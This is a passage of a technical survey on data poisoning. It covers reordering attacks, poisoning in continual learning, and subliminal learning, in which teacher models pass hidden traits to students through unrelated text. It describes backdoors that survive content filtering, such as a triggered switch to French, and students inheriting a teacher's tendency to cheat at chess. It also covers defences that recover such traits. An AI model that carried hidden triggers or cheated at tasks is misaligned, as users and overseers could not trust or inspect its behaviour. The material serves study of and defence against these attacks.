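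A learner can avoid reordering attacks more easily by making its result independent of the order in which it receives the data, as Levine and Feizi's does. Certificates that assume a fixed batch order don't cover an attacker who changes that order. Random shuffling works only if the attacker can't interfere afterwards, and Shumailov and colleagues' attacker can intervene between the shuffle and the model.

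### Poisoning a sequence of tasks

In continual learning, the data arrive as a sequence of tasks, and the learner updates one model after each task without keeping the old data. Order is then part of the problem itself. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study learners that choose new parameters w by minimising

(average loss on task t) + ½ (w − w_{t−1})ᵀ H_t (w − w_{t−1}).

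The second term penalises moving away from the previous parameters w_{t−1}, and the matrix H_t sets how strongly it does so in each direction.

The attacker sees the current model and dataset and can poison K of the T tasks, adding to each a perturbation whose expected squared size is at most M. The attack is "shifted" if the perturbation has a nonzero mean given everything the attacker knows. In an unshifted attack, the attacker can place the perturbation along a sensitive direction but can't choose its sign. Attacks are frequent if K grows in proportion to T, and infrequent if K stays fixed. They are unbounded if M grows at least in proportion to T, and bounded if it grows more slowly.

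| Tasks attacked | Size of each attack | Shifted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee that the excess risk falls to zero |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No such guarantee |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Excess risk falls to zero if the learner rejects suspicious tasks |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | Excess risk falls to zero |

The two negative results are the main limitation. For some problems, no choice of H_t guarantees convergence, even if all tasks come from the same distribution.

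To see where these results come from, suppose each of T tasks provides one noisy measurement of the same number, and the learner averages them.

- If the attacker adds s to a fixed fraction f of the measurements, the average is off by fs, however many tasks follow.
- If it adds noise with mean zero and variance M to the same fraction, the expected squared error rises by fM/T. This vanishes as T grows if M grows more slowly than T, but not if M keeps pace with T.
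- If it adds s to only K measurements, the average is off by Ks/T. The attacker can make s as large as it likes, so the learner has to reject extreme values.

Hu and Duan set their rejection threshold so that, with probability 1 − δ, no clean task exceeds it. The threshold must then be of order √(T/δ), so the attacker can add shifts up to that size without detection. The resulting squared error is of order (K√(T/δ)/T)² = K²/(δT), which is the rate in their theorem for infrequent attacks. Their test compares two consecutive updates in a way that cancels the influence of older tasks, to distinguish an attack on the current task from the lingering effect of an earlier one. If the result is too large, the learner discards both updates.

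In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each divided into 100 tasks, this test detected all 10 poisoned tasks. It used a simpler threshold than the theorem's, based on recent scores. With K = 10, T = 100 and δ = 0.05, K²/(δT) is 20 in units of the noise variance, so the theorem guarantees little for a sequence this short. Reducing this figure to 0.05 would take 40,000 tasks.

The positive result for frequent attacks is also limited, because it covers only attackers whose noise has zero mean. A real attacker has no reason to keep the mean at zero, and one who poisons a fixed share of tasks with bounded shifts falls under the first row of the table.

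Formally, this attacker is a sequence of kernels, one per task, each of which may depend on the past but not on future tasks. The model resembles malicious noise, except that the attacker chooses which tasks to corrupt. The added detail makes the analysis much harder. Hu and Duan prove their convergence results for linear regression with one true set of parameters and attacks that change only the target values. Their method for frequent attacks needs further assumptions, and its improved bound applies to a special case. The theory also doesn't cover learners that store old examples. In the experiments, one such learner did better than a standard penalty method under infrequent attacks and worse under frequent ones.

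### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer can read every example in a dataset and still not know what a model will learn from it. In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that the student can also pick up traits that the outputs don't mention, and called this subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) recounts an example in which a teacher instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. Students trained on those numbers chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did.

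Gisler and colleagues tested whether this also happens when the meaning of the text is fixed in advance. They used GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. The teacher, instructed to love a particular animal, repeatedly paraphrased 1,000 given sentences. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1. For the unrelated sentences, they also removed paraphrases containing words connected with the animal. Each student trained on 10,000 paraphrases and then answered 50 questions about its favourite animal 200 times each. The table gives the percentage-point increase in preference for the animal over a student trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no such instruction.

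| Animal | Sentences unrelated to animals | Sentences hostile to the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

A student could thus come to prefer dolphins by training on thousands of insults to dolphins. Repetition of the word doesn't explain this, because hostile sentences paraphrased by the neutral teacher produced no significant increase in the preference. The teacher also rarely softened or reversed the insults. Gisler and colleagues checked several thousand paraphrases and found seven such sentences for dolphins and two for eagles. But only two of the five animals showed a strong effect, no humans rated the paraphrases, and a preference for an animal is a simple trait.

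More complex traits can also pass from teacher to student. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contains a female name, then trained a student on number sequences from that teacher. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. It acquired this backdoor even though none of its training examples contained the trigger or the response, so counting poisoned examples by their content would give zero. In another experiment, students trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

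How much a student model learns from its teacher depends on what the student receives. Dubiński and colleagues also taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. The predictions of a student trained on the teacher's next-word probabilities explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, while those of a student trained only on the teacher's text explained none. An attacker who can publish only finished text may therefore transmit less than these experiments suggest.

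### Why the starting model matters

A theorem by Cloud and colleagues, as Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, summarise it, states that one sufficiently small gradient step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, provided both start from the same parameters. A simplified version takes a few lines. Let the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ, and let J(x) be the derivative of the model's output on x with respect to its parameters. The teacher's output on x then differs from the starting model's by about J(x)Δ. A student that takes a step of size a to reduce the squared difference moves by

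a J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ.

The inner product of this step with Δ is a‖J(x)Δ‖², which can't be negative, whatever x is about. If the student starts from a different model, its own derivatives replace the first J(x), and the argument fails.

A toy example shows the same data affecting one student and not another. Each model multiplies two features of a prompt by two weights and adds the results, and the weights start at 0. The question "Do you like owls?" has the features (0, 1), so a teacher with the weights (0, 1) answers 1, which means yes. Two unrelated prompts have the features (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and the teacher answers them with 0.1 and −0.1. A student with the same features takes one step of size 1 on both answers, which gives it the weights

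0.1 × (1, 0.1) − 0.1 × (1, −0.1) = (0, 0.02).

The student now answers the owl question with 0.02. Suppose a second student, a different model, represents both unrelated prompts as (1, 0). The two answers cancel, so its weights stay at (0, 0) and its answer to the owl question does not change. The corrupted distribution P̃ is the same for both students, so any measure of harm that depends only on P and P̃ gives them the same value.

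Experiments with real models are broadly consistent with this. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the preference for owls passes between models derived from the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Gisler and colleagues mention other work that found transfer between different base models, but the text used there still contained hints of the trait after filtering.

A shared base model does not guarantee transfer, though. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), two Llama-3 students barely changed, even though a search method could recover the teacher's instruction from the same data. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, obtained preferences of almost 100% with Llama 3.1. The training procedure probably explains much of the difference, so a threat model would have to specify both the procedure and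 the base model.

The theorem doesn't identify which features of the text carry the trait, and several explanations compete:

- Zur and colleagues proposed that some number tokens and animal names share directions in the model's output layer, so that making one more likely also raises the other.
- Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer doesn't require this overlap. They traced most of the signal to a small share of "divergence tokens".
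- Hadley and Gultepe attribute the link between trait and text to meaningless irregularities in the shared weights. When they added random noise to the weights before copying them to teacher and student, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.
- Other researchers found that the student learns something close to a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations.

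The noise experiment is good evidence against the idea that transfer depends on meaningful associations, such as between cats and the number nine, because noise should weaken them. Hadley and Gultepe don't claim that irregularities are the only cause. They also find that the steering-vector account fits students whose teachers had a steering vector added, but not students whose teachers received a written instruction. Dubiński and colleagues found that a steering vector predicted the random network as well as the student did on familiar inputs, but much worse on unfamiliar ones. The explanations based on divergence tokens and irregular weights are compatible, because the first describes where the signal is in the text and the second describes why it is there.

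### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

Most defences against subliminal learning require the defender to know the trait, but someone worried about a hidden trait usually doesn't know what it is. Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the changes that training makes to the student's parameters. They use one teacher to generate datasets for several tasks and train a separate copy of the base model on each. If the teacher has a trait, it should shift the parameters of all the copies in much the same direction, while the changes from learning each task should vary between copies.

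Let Δ̄ be the average change in parameters and S the matrix that describes how the changes vary around that average. Their estimate of the trait's direction is S⁻¹Δ̄, scaled to length 1. Suppose the changes have only two components:

| Component | Average | Variance | Average divided by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 10 | 50 | 0.2 |
| Trait | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

The average change points almost entirely towards the skill. If the two components vary independently, applying S⁻¹ divides each component's average by that component's variance, and the result points almost entirely towards the trait.

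Egan and colleagues define the inconsistency of a direction as its variance divided by its squared average. In this example, it is 0.5 for the skill and 0.01 for the trait. They prove that the share of the estimate's squared length that points away from the trait is at most the squared ratio of the trait's inconsistency to the skill's, (0.01/0.5)² = 0.0004, plus a small error term. The theorem assumes that the trait varies much less across tasks than any skill does, that its strength is uncorrelated with the skills, and that the parts specific to single tasks average out.

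They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with teachers that had preferences for particular animals, using nine tasks to estimate the direction and a tenth to check it. Removing the right amount of that direction from the tenth student eliminated the preference without harming its performance on the task. Moving the student much further along the direction made it mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so an investigator could discover the trait without guessing it first.

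The method returns a direction even when there is no trait, so someone has to interpret the result. All the tests used simple animal preferences, one base model and the same instruction for every task. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait that passes unevenly is less of a threat because the student won't show it reliably. This argument is less convincing for backdoors. The student that answered in French after only 23.5% of female names would still be dangerous if it gave a harmful response instead. Egan and colleagues list such conditional traits as future work.

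### Budgets that refer to the learner

The share or number of corrupted examples describes subliminal learning poorly. If the teacher wrote the whole dataset, the attacker has corrupted 100% of it. Voting among models trained on disjoint parts of the data then doesn't help, because the teacher wrote every part.

A more useful budget could limit the teacher instead. The attacker could choose any teacher whose parameters lie within a distance r of the student's base model, and P̃ would be the distribution of that teacher's outputs. The set of allowed distributions is much smaller than a total variation ball. For one small step, the formula above implies that the student moves by at most arλ, averaged over prompts, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x). This bound no longer applies over a full training run, because J changes.

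Such a budget also requires the defender to know who wrote the data and to have access to the teacher's parameters. Someone who receives a file of numbers from the web has neither that knowledge nor that access. Any guarantee would hold only for one base model and training procedure, so a publisher couldn't certify a dataset once for every model that might later train on it.
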